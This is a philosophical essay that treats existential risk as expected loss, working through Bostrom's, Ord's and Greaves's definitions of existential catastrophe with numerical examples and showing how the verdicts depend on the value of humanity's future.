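# Existential risk as expected loss: why the concept presupposes a valuable future

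## Risk, loss and the future of humanity

An existential risk is a chance that human beings and whatever might descend from them will come to an early end, or survive only in a condition that rules out most of what they could have become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), where his examples included nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid impact and a badly programmed superintelligence.

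Philosophers who think existential risks are exceptionally grave usually argue that extinction would do more than kill the people alive at the time. It would also prevent all later generations from existing, and whatever they would have enjoyed, discovered or built would be lost. On this reasoning, the gravity of the risk depends on the size of the loss, most of which lies in the future. The idea of measuring a risk by a loss is much older than the study of human extinction, and it has a precise form.

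### Risk as expected loss

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that might happen. Technical writers use the word in several narrower ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five. "Risk" can mean the cause of a possible harm, as when doctors call smoking a health risk, or the probability of the harm. It can also mean the expectation value of the harm, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but risk analysts began to call them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. Many disciplines now treat expectation value as the standard meaning of "risk", though several philosophers have objected that it leaves out things a risk assessment should include.

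Take a firm that owns a warehouse worth 100 (the unit does not matter) and faces a 10 per cent chance that fire destroys it this year. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a smaller fire that does damage of 40, the firm adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 and arrives at 12. In general, with possible losses L₁, L₂ and so on, and their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

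The expected loss of 12 is an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In any actual year the firm loses nothing, 40 or 100, but it needs the average to make decisions. A sprinkler system that cut the chance of total destruction from 10 to 4 per cent would lower the expected loss by 6, so by this calculation the firm should buy it at any price below 6.

Statistical decision theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choosing on uncertain evidence, gives the same idea a more general form. Its central device is the loss function, a rule that attaches a number to every combination of a decision and a state of the world. In the notation of the University of Bath's *Statistical Decision Theory*, a chapter of course notes, θ stands for the unknown state of the world, d for the decision, L(θ, d) for the loss, and π(θ) for the probability distribution over the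 possible states. The expected loss of the decision is then

ρ(π, d) = ∫ L(θ, d) π(θ) dθ

where the integral replaces the sum because the states may form a continuous range. Statisticians call this quantity the risk of the decision, and they look for the decision that makes it smallest.

Hoff (2013), in *Statistical decision problems*, gives two reasons to look at the average loss rather than the median or the worst case. The first is that the average determines the total over many repetitions. This matters to an insurer with ten thousand warehouses, but it is a poor reason to use the average for an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction. The second is a theorem about preferences among gambles. Suppose that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the person's preference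 between them, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Then there is some loss function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the lower expected loss.

Critics object to the condition about mixing because it implies that some common kinds of aversion to uncertainty are irrational. The theorem doesn't apply to anyone who holds that extinction is infinitely bad, because that view violates the condition about infinity.

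The theorem also does not determine which preferences a person should have. Hoff illustrates this with two ways of estimating a quantity whose true value is 0. The first is off by 0.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.6 with probability 0.1. The second is off by 0.2 with probability 0.7 and by 0.3 with probability 0.3. If the loss is the size of the error, the expected losses are 0.15 and 0.23, so the first method is better. If only errors above 0.5 do harm, the second method is better, because the first has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm and the second has none. The better method depends on the loss function, even though the probabilities stay the same.

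### Compared with what, and by what measure

Any figure for a loss depends on the choice of a baseline and a standard of value. The baseline is the outcome or prospect we compare the bad outcome with, and the standard of value determines how much worse the bad outcome is.

In the warehouse example, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. Suppose a cautious buyer would pay 100 for the warehouse today. Suppose also that, if it does not burn, its value is equally likely to rise to 180 because of a new rail terminal or to fall to 60. The average of those two values is 120.

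| Baseline | Loss if the warehouse burns down | Expected loss at a 10 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 100 | 10 |
| Average of the possible futures | 120 | 12 |
| Best possible future | 180 | 18 |

All of these figures are arithmetically correct. An owner who claims 18 and an accountant who allows 10 disagree about what the owner lost, though they may agree entirely about the fire and its probability.

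The baseline, in which the warehouse stands, can also be worse than the fire. If the building is so decayed that keeping it will cost 30 more than it will ever earn, and the fire would leave nothing to clear up, then a fire now saves the owner 30. The "expected loss" is 0.10 × (−30) = −3, which is a gain. Whether the fire is a loss or a gain can't be determined from the fire alone, because it depends on what the warehouse would have been worth had it stood.

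Safety engineers often measure the severity of an accident by the number of people it kills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other measures of severity yield other measures of risk. A fire in an empty warehouse has an expected loss of 10 in money but zero in lives. Often there is no agreed unit. Berger (1985), in *Utility and Loss*, gives the example of a business that cares about its prestige and its customers' goodwill but has no clear way to put a figure on either. A business at least has market prices for much of what it owns, but the future of humanity has no market price, so anyone who wants to say how large a loss its destruction would be has to take the standard of value from ethics.

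### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom describes the magnitude of a risk by three variables. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Severity, which he called "intensity" in 2002, is how badly the risk would affect each member of the group. Probability is the best current subjective estimate of the chance that the bad outcome happens. Scope and severity give six boxes, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
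|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A group can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it. A terminal disaster either annihilates the group or permanently cripples it, leaving its members no hope of anything like the life they wanted. For a single person, Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, along with death. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, as well as a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events could still be terminal for the peoples they struck.

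The table leaves out probability, which Bostrom treats as a third dimension in addition to the other two. Because he means subjective probability, a risk can be real at the time even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because the decision-makers could not rule out the disaster.

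The scheme closely resembles expected loss, since scope and severity together indicate how large the loss would be and probability weights it. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a later version of the table in 2008. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) makes the link to expected loss explicit, interpreting the 2008 version as based on the idea of risk as probability multiplied by consequences. That version replaces the 2002 table's "global" with "transgenerational" as the scope of an existential risk, so the group at risk plainly includes people not yet born.

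Bostrom's 2002 definition covers risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 restatement covers any risk that threatens such life with "premature extinction", or threatens to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of "desirable future development". The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately broader than *Homo sapiens*, since it includes descendants who might differ from present people as much as we differ from our remote ancestors. The word "humanity" has that broad sense from here on. The bad outcome itself is an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is the chance of one.

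The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) still uses the 2013 wording. It separates existential risks from "global catastrophic risks", a looser term for very large disasters that has no single agreed, precise definition. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe. An unbreakable worldwide tyranny could be another, even if it left billions of people alive.

The restated definition relies on both things that a loss requires, a baseline and a standard of value. Extinction can be "premature" only in comparison with a longer history that humanity would otherwise have had. Calling a development "desirable" requires some standard, which the definition does not specify. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes a rival definition in terms of lost expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). It also leaves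 the standard open, using "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument that the future makes up most of the loss is older than the term "existential risk". At the end of a long book on ethics and personal identity, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

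1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

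Anyone who counts only deaths will agree with the majority that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 80 million would add about 1 per cent to the death toll. Parfit disagreed with the majority because he was measuring the possible history of civilisation. He noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the part that has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. The 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants who live through the rest of that history, but a war that killed everyone would end it.

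Parfit thought that people with quite different values could agree that the destruction of humanity would be terrible. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree because it would vastly reduce the happiness there could have been. Others care most about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds would probably come in future centuries.

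Suppose the lives of everyone now alive are worth 100 in total, each life counting equally, and later generations would add a value of F. Assume for the moment that the survivors of a war that kills 99 per cent of people are certain to rebuild, and that their descendants' future is as good as the one peace would have brought. The difference between peace and that war is then 99, and the difference between that war and one that kills everyone is 1 + F. Parfit is right that the second difference is greater if F is more than 98, that is, if all later generations together are worth at least about as much as the people alive today, which anyone who expects a billion years of flourishing would readily accept.

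This result depends on the assumption that the survivors would rebuild. If they recover only with probability r, and humanity otherwise dies out, the first difference grows to 99 + (1 − r)F and the second shrinks to 1 + rF. At r = 0.9, F has to exceed 122.5 for the second difference to be greater. At r = 0.5 or less, no positive value of F is enough, because the war that kills 99 per cent already removes at least half of the expected future. A lower r moves part of the loss of F from the second difference to the first without making F matter less.

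Which difference is greater therefore depends on F. If F is very large, the death of the last 80 million people is a far greater loss than the death of the 7.92 billion before them. If F is zero, the majority is right and the second difference is tiny. If F is below −1, because future generations would on balance have lives better not lived, the second difference is negative, and by this measure the war that kills everyone is a lesser loss than the war that leaves survivors. The warehouse that costs more to keep than it earns is a parallel case. The claim that most of what is at stake in an existential catastrophe lies in the future thus depends on what that future would be worth.

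The expected loss from extinction also depends on whether a future that never comes about can count as a loss. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, regardless of who has that welfare or when they live. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. F, the value of the future, therefore includes the welfare of every later generation if the total view is right, but nothing for people whom extinction prevents from being born if the person-affecting view is right. Philosophers have debated which view to accept since before Parfit wrote.

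## How existential catastrophe is defined: lost potential and lost expected value

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe covers only extinction, the worst outcome in Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Cotton-Barratt and Ord state it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They like its clarity and recommend the term "extinction risk" to anyone who means only that, but they reject it as a definition of existential catastrophe because humanity could lose nearly all of its potential and still survive for a long time.

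### Extinction alone

The narrowest version of the definition mentions only the human species. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024) finds two faults with it. The first is that it ignores when extinction happens. The species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will reach a state that supports no life. Extinction at that point would take away nothing that humanity could still have had, so the definition needs the word "premature".

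The other fault is the restriction to *Homo sapiens*, which Bostrom's broader wording avoids. Genetically enhanced people or artificial minds might replace the species. If the successors were intelligent and sentient (able to have good and bad experiences), this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves adds that even a takeover by machines that feel nothing need not be a catastrophe, provided the machines went on to create many other beings with good lives.

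Location does not matter either. If people left an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well on other planets, Earth's emptiness would not be an existential catastrophe. But our extinction would be no less of a loss if an unrelated alien civilisation survived. With these corrections, the definition becomes the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

Even the corrected definition is too narrow, because it counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts, agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, but most of the damage came thousands of years earlier, when the regime took power and escape became impossible. Greaves gives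 two more examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

### Potential, and four ways to lose it

Bostrom's definition covers these cases because it also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. His 2013 paper divided existential catastrophes into four classes by how they relate to "technological maturity", a condition in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

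| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers, or progress levels off far below what is possible |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Machines without consciousness inherit the world |
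| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | A prosperous mature civilisation destroys itself in a war |

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) instead sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one with an intact civilisation of little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). The surveillance regime is a dystopia in Ord's scheme. In Bostrom's, it is permanent stagnation if the regime holds technology back, and flawed realisation if technology reaches maturity under its rule.

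Both schemes include catastrophes that might go unnoticed. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post that compares the main definitions, quotes several of Ord's examples. If humanity's potential far exceeds its present state, then locking in that state forever would be an existential catastrophe, and so would permanently giving up further technological progress. Ord compares this with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may determine the course of its whole life. Ord also dates a slow catastrophe to its point of no return, so if a warming climate were going to ruin humanity's prospects centuries from now, the existential catastrophe would happen when that outcome became unavoidable.

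Some writers think the concept has become too broad. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a civilisation could live happily on Earth until the Sun died, or last until the end of the universe with less welfare than we had hoped, and still count as having suffered an "existential" catastrophe. Arepo would prefer to separate how long civilisation lasts from how good life in it is. There is a case for doing so when estimating each quantity, since evidence about one may have little bearing on the other. But a term that covered only the length of the future would leave out the surveillance regime, which is the reason for extending the concept beyond extinction. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential", but replies that the broader concept would need a definition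 under any name.

### A regime with a slight chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example to show where Bostrom's definition becomes unclear. A totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but humanity now has a slight chance of escaping one day. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. But it is odd to call it one if humanity later escapes and recovers, since the loss of potential was then not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and they define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...".

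Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 1,000 and life under the regime is worth nothing, and that humanity was certain to flourish before the takeover. If the chance of escape is 5 per cent, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 1,000 to 50. That is a loss of 95 per cent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone escapes later. If the rulers then close the last route out, the expected value falls from 50 to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost most of what remained. (If humanity escapes instead, the expected value rises from 50 to 1,000, a gain they call an "existential eucatastrophe".)

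The takeover reduces expected value by 950 and the closing of the last route reduces it by only 50, yet both meet the definition, because each loss is measured against the expected value just before the event. An event can therefore be an existential catastrophe and destroy fairly little value, if earlier events have already destroyed nearly all of it. Comparing the severity of two such events requires the amounts lost as well as the fractions.

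Five years after he and Cotton-Barratt proposed this definition, Ord returned to the older word "potential" and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes cases in which the destruction is only nearly complete and "some remote chance of recovery" remains, so the regime with a slight chance of escape qualifies. Ord leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential is gone and very little remains. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" of potential into the definition, so that nobody takes "destruction" to mean total destruction, and would put smaller lasting losses in a separate category. Ord also deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, which is where his definition could diverge from the one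 based on expected value.

### Loss judged afterwards and loss judged beforehand

An existential catastrophe can also be defined retrospectively, by the actual rather than the expected loss of value. Greaves considers defining it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. By that value she means the difference in value between humanity continuing and humanity going extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes what humanity does for or to other animals, but excludes anything good that would happen regardless, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

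On this backward-looking definition, whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on how long the regime actually lasts. If the regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling, people living just after the takeover can say only that it is about 99 per cent likely to be an existential catastrophe. On a forward-looking definition, they can call it one straight away, because the takeover has removed 99 per cent of the expected value.

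The choice of definition does not change the expected loss, provided the calculation is consistent. Suppose such a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the regime would then have a 99 per cent chance of lasting. A flourishing future is again worth 1,000 and the regime is worth nothing. Looking back, the loss is 1,000 if the regime lasts and zero if it falls, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.99 × 1,000 = 99. Looking forward, the takeover reduces expected value by 990, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 990 = 99. Greaves similarly points out that preventing the takeover reduces existential risk on either definition.

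The definitions disagree about some events. Greaves imagines helping someone across a road. The few seconds' delay affects which people meet and which children they have, and a century later someone born as a result sets up a permanent tyranny. In hindsight, helping caused the loss of most of humanity's future, so it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster, so the example gives no reason to spend money preventing people from helping each other across roads.

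One way to avoid the strange result is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. This works fairly well for an ordinary disaster such as the tsunami of 26 December 2004, since the deaths it caused are part of what people mean by "the tsunami". It fails for existential catastrophes, because nearly all of the loss from extinction or a permanent tyranny is spread over the centuries that follow. Another way is to require that the event led to the loss in a reasonably predictable way. Greaves accepts that this would deal with the road-crossing case, but a test of predictability already depends on what people could have expected beforehand. She thinks it may be more natural to use expected value from the start.

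### Greaves's inequality

To say that an event "brings about" a loss of expected value, one has to compare the expected value with and without the event. Greaves does this with an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V assigns a value to each complete way the world could go. The distribution p gives the probabilities of these possible worlds, given the evidence a particular evaluator has at a particular time, and E[V, p] is the expected value under p. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The distributions p_C and p_X are p adjusted to make C and X certain, respectively. The "large fraction" is α, a number less than 1.

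The left side is therefore the expected value that C takes away. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would take away, which is the value of humanity's future. Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark on the assumption that it would be enormously bad. She notes that anyone who rejects this assumption needs a different benchmark.

Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 1,000, a future of permanent subsistence farming is worth 100, and immediate extinction is worth zero. The probabilities are 60 per cent for flourishing and 40 per cent for subsistence, so the expected value is 600 + 40 = 640. A nuclear war would change the probabilities to 5 per cent for flourishing, 55 per cent for subsistence and 40 per cent for immediate extinction. The expected value would then be 50 + 55 = 105, a loss of about 84 per cent. The war is therefore an existential catastrophe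 if the threshold α is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent. Greaves regards both figures as reasonable and thinks the vagueness is appropriate, because the concept is vague in the same way.

The inequality gives the same result wherever one puts zero on the scale of value. Someone who also counted everything humanity has achieved so far might add 5,000 to each outcome. The expected value would then be 5,640 before the war and 5,105 after it, and extinction would be worth 5,000. The war would still remove 535 of the 640 by which the expected value had exceeded the value of extinction. If one compared 535 with the whole 5,640 instead, the loss would look like less than a tenth, and the answer would depend on how much of the past one included.

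Greaves uses expected value because it is the standard measure in decision theory. People who prefer another way of valuing uncertain prospects can substitute their own measure without changing the structure of the definition.

### Causing a loss and learning of one

Greaves treats the change from p to p_C as a calculation that anyone can do in advance, rather than a comparison of an evaluator's probabilities before and after the event. That comparison would give the wrong answer for extinction, which leaves no evaluator with any probabilities. It would also count mere changes of mind. If the probabilities were a person's actual degrees of belief, a bad day or a tingle in the little finger could be an existential catastrophe if it made that person gloomy enough about the future. Greaves considers two versions of the calculation.

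The familiar version is conditioning, which discards every possible world in which C does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Greaves tests it on a case she calls *Secret Lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the rulers' inner circle knows that the regime has powerful AI technology that makes it permanent. Let D be the event that humanity discovers this. Intuitively, the takeover was the existential catastrophe, and D only reveals it.

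A numerical example shows why conditioning conflicts with this intuition. Suppose recovery is worth 1,000 and a permanent dictatorship 10, and that permanence is only 10 per cent likely on the evidence humanity has before the discovery. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = 901. Suppose also that compelling evidence of permanence would have a 50 per cent chance of coming to light if the regime were permanent, and a 0.1 per cent chance, through some misleading accident, if it were not. Conditioning on D raises the probability of permanence from 10 to about 98 per cent and lowers the expected value to about 28. By this calculation the discovery destroys 97 per cent of the value of the future, which makes it an existential catastrophe. The expected value based on the rulers' evidence would barely change, because they already knew the regime was permanent.

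The other version, which Greaves prefers, is counterfactual imaging. Each world in which C does not happen passes its probability on to the worlds that might have come about if C had happened, with everything before C left as it was. A discovery does not reach back and make a regime permanent. When one images on D, the worlds in which the regime can still fall pass their 90 per cent to worlds in which it can still fall but people have misleading evidence that it can't. The probability of permanence stays at 10 per cent, the expected value stays at 901, and D is no catastrophe. (If the false news led the resistance to give up, imaging would count that loss, because the news would have caused it.)

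The same contrast appears in Newcomb's problem, where an action is good evidence that a predictor has already put a million dollars in a box but does not cause the money to be there. Conditioning on the action raises the probability that the money is in the box, which favours the action, while imaging on it leaves that probability unchanged.

Greaves thinks the choice makes little practical difference. Even if D counted as an existential catastrophe, plausibly nothing could make D less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely, so nobody would have reason to spend money on preventing the discovery. Her argument for imaging, which seems sound but modest, is that it distinguishes a catastrophe from evidence of one.

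Even with imaging, the verdict can depend on how one describes the event C. Suppose that humanity's future was worth 1,000 before the takeover in *Secret Lock-in*. If C is "a permanent dictatorship takes over", imaging reduces the expected value to 10, and C is an existential catastrophe. If C is "a dictatorship takes over", and permanence is only 10 per cent likely on the evidence, the expected value falls to 901, a loss of about a tenth. Both descriptions fit the same takeover, but Greaves's verdict that it was the catastrophe requires the fuller one, which only the inner circle could have given at the time.

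### Evidence or chance

The difficulty about descriptions arises because the probabilities in the inequality reflect what an evaluator knows. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, and a definition that uses them would avoid the difficulty. Greaves sets out such a definition, in which an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of humanity's future, calculated from the objective chances, falls by more than the fraction α of its value at the earlier time. In *Secret Lock-in*, the chance of recovery collapses at the takeover, whether or not anyone knows it, and the discovery does not lower it further.

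This definition also deals better with catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. An evaluator in 2023 already gives it a probability of 1, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes anything, and the inequality does not classify it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that the label is relative to a time, so the tyranny *was* an existential catastrophe by the evidence available before it began. She compares the difficulty with the "problem of old evidence" in the philosophy of science, where a fact scientists already know seems unable to raise the probability of a theory, and she expects an adequate answer to one problem to provide an answer to the other.

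It is hard to say what objective chances are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the chance of whatever actually happens was always 1, so no event could lower the expected value of the future. The definition needs chances like those people ascribe to a coin toss, or like the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such chances belong to some level of description above physics, and they may differ between chemistry, psychology and political science. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities because they do not require choosing a level, but grants that others could reasonably prefer objective chances. Evidential probabilities are more useful for deciding what to do, because people can act on their evidence but can act on objective chances only as far as they know them.

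### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves argues that the older definitions in terms of potential, properly understood, are equivalent to a definition in terms of expected value. In her argument, she considers three possible meanings of "potential".

Potential could mean the value of the best future still possible, as Ord mentions in a note. In this sense, potential can fall but never rise. Greaves draws an analogy with someone who skips a party where they would have met a soulmate, and so perhaps loses forever the life they would have had together. But hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. The person might meet the soulmate elsewhere, and even after extinction a freak fluctuation of matter could in principle put humanity back together. If bare possibility is enough, no catastrophe reduces humanity's potential.

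Greaves's second objection uses a less far-fetched case. In *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a global regime is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so potential in this sense has not fallen. Yet 99 per cent of the probability has moved from much better futures to much worse ones. Greaves concludes that a definition must account for how likely the futures are, and the usual way to do that is to take their expected value.

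Another way for a defender of potential to account for probability is to count only realistically possible futures. Greaves replies that the line between a realistic possibility and a remote one must itself be a matter of probability, which leads naturally to expected value. But one could draw that line without adopting expected value, by defining potential as the value of the best future with a probability of at least 5 per cent. The dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape would then count as an existential catastrophe. However, a regime with a 6 per cent chance of escape would destroy no potential and one with a 4 per cent chance would destroy all of it, although the two prospects are almost equally bad. Expected value has no such jump, which is a better reason to prefer it than the fact that probabilities matter.

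"Potential" could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This is close to the everyday sense of the word, in which a gifted student who never works has wasted her potential without losing it. Greaves rejects this reading because assuming ideal conduct rules out many of the scenarios that people worry about, which are catastrophes precisely because humanity behaves badly in them.

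This objection applies only to some dictatorships. If a dictatorship lasts because its rulers choose to stay in power, ideal conduct would include their resignation, so the reading wrongly implies that the takeover destroyed no potential. But if it lasts because of machinery that nobody can switch off, not even the rulers, the best possible conduct would still leave a bad future, and the reading correctly implies that potential was lost. Because the reading fails in the first case, Greaves is right that it can't serve as a general definition.

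The remaining reading, potential as expected value, makes the equivalence true by definition, so the substantive part of Greaves's conclusion is her rejection of the other two readings. People who use the word "potential" may still partly mean the best possible future, as Ord's example of fixing the present state for ever helps to show. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 and an endless continuation of the present is worth 100. An optimist who thinks humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the best future, and will otherwise stay as it is, calculates an expected value of 820. Fixing the present state then destroys 720, or 88 per cent of it. For a pessimist who puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected value is 145, and fixing the present state destroys 45, or 31 per cent. Measured against the best possible future, the loss is 90 per cent for both.

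On the expected-value definition, the pessimist should not call the end of progress an existential catastrophe, but on the best-future definition it is one however unlikely progress was. The two owners in the warehouse table differ in the same way, since one measured the loss from the average of the possible futures and the other from the best of them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice that measuring from the best future makes every failure to achieve something extremely good a catastrophe. For example, a planet on which life might have arisen but never did would be undergoing an existential catastrophe for billions of years. Expected value is the better measure for weighing one risk against another, because it counts the loss of a possible future in proportion to how likely that future was. A writer who calls stagnation an existential catastrophe may be relying on the best-future definition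 without saying so.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Bostrom's definition requires the destruction of potential to be permanent, and Ord intends the same. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition has no such requirement, and neither does the inequality. Arepo thinks the requirement is unnecessary. Ord himself expects every dystopia to end eventually, more likely in extinction or collapse than in recovery. Most of the loss would therefore come from humanity dying out sooner than it needed to, and Arepo would classify the dystopia as a cause of premature extinction. Arepo accepts that this argument does not cover a regime that rules until the end of the universe.

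Arepo also argues that if "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is unlikely, no sharp line separates an unrecoverable state from an ordinary setback. Even the 2008 financial crisis may have made premature extinction slightly more likely, and on some assumptions humanity's prospects are already poor enough to count as unrecoverable. This is a fair criticism of treating permanence as a separate category, and it applies equally to the "large fraction" in the expected-value definitions. Greaves accepts vagueness about the fraction but keeps the word "permanent" for a different reason.

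Her reason is a case she calls *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In this century, a powerful sadist creates people whose whole lives are torture, and creates more of them than the expected number of people who will ever live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. Suppose that the future was worth 1,000 in expectation and that the victims' lives are worth −1,000 in total. The sadist has then reduced the expected value by as much as immediate extinction would have, so the event satisfies the inequality for any α below 1 and counts as an existential catastrophe.

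Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic, and she doesn't suggest that it is less bad than extinction. She would exclude it because the catastrophes people have reason to fear in practice reduce welfare across humanity's whole future, and a narrower definition keeps attention on them. She therefore prefers the definition "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", with evidential probabilities, counterfactual imaging, and extinction as the baseline for measuring the fraction. To cover every event as bad as extinction, the definition would have to omit "permanent".

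In one sense the sadist's damage is permanent too, because the total value of the future from the 2020s onwards will always be lower than it would have been. To rule out this sense, Greaves asks, for each later date, whether the event took away a large fraction of the expected value of the future *from that date on*. After 2200 the answer is no for the sadist's crime, but for extinction it is yes at every date when humanity would otherwise have had a future.

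The dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape counts as an existential catastrophe under this test only if the probabilities are based on the evidence available at the takeover. On that evidence, the regime reduces the expected value of the future from every later date by 99 per cent. If one instead waited to see whether the loss lasted, and humanity did escape, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. This is the difficulty that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition.

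## What the definition implies if the future has no positive value

Greaves's inequality compares the loss from any event with D, the loss from immediate, painless extinction. D is the value of humanity's future. An event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than αD, where α is a large fraction such as 0.9. Greaves assumes that D is large and positive. She does not work through the other cases, but they follow from her formula.

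### The inequality when D is positive, zero or negative

Extinction is the easiest event to test because the loss it causes is D, the expected value of the future. By this test, it is an existential catastrophe if D > αD, or equivalently (1 − α)D > 0. Since α is less than 1, extinction meets this condition if D is positive, but not if D is zero or negative.

The sign of D also affects which other events qualify. When D is positive, an event has to do a great deal of damage to reach the threshold, as Greaves intends. When D is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any loss exceeds it, however small. When D is negative, the threshold is negative, so even an event that changes nothing qualifies, because its loss of zero exceeds the threshold.

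Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 90 per cent chance of one worth −20, and that extinction is worth zero. Then

D = 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × (−20) = 10 − 18 = −8

and at α = 0.9 the threshold is −7.2. A sneeze that makes no difference to anything causes a loss of 0, which is more than −7.2, so the sneeze is an existential catastrophe. A reform that improves humanity's prospects by 5 is one as well, because a gain of 5 is a loss of −5. Extinction raises expected value from −8 to zero. That is a loss of −8, which is below the threshold, so extinction is not an existential catastrophe.

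| Value of the future (D) | Threshold at α = 0.9 | Event that changes nothing | Event that causes a loss of 1 | Immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 0 | 0 | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| −8 | −7.2 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

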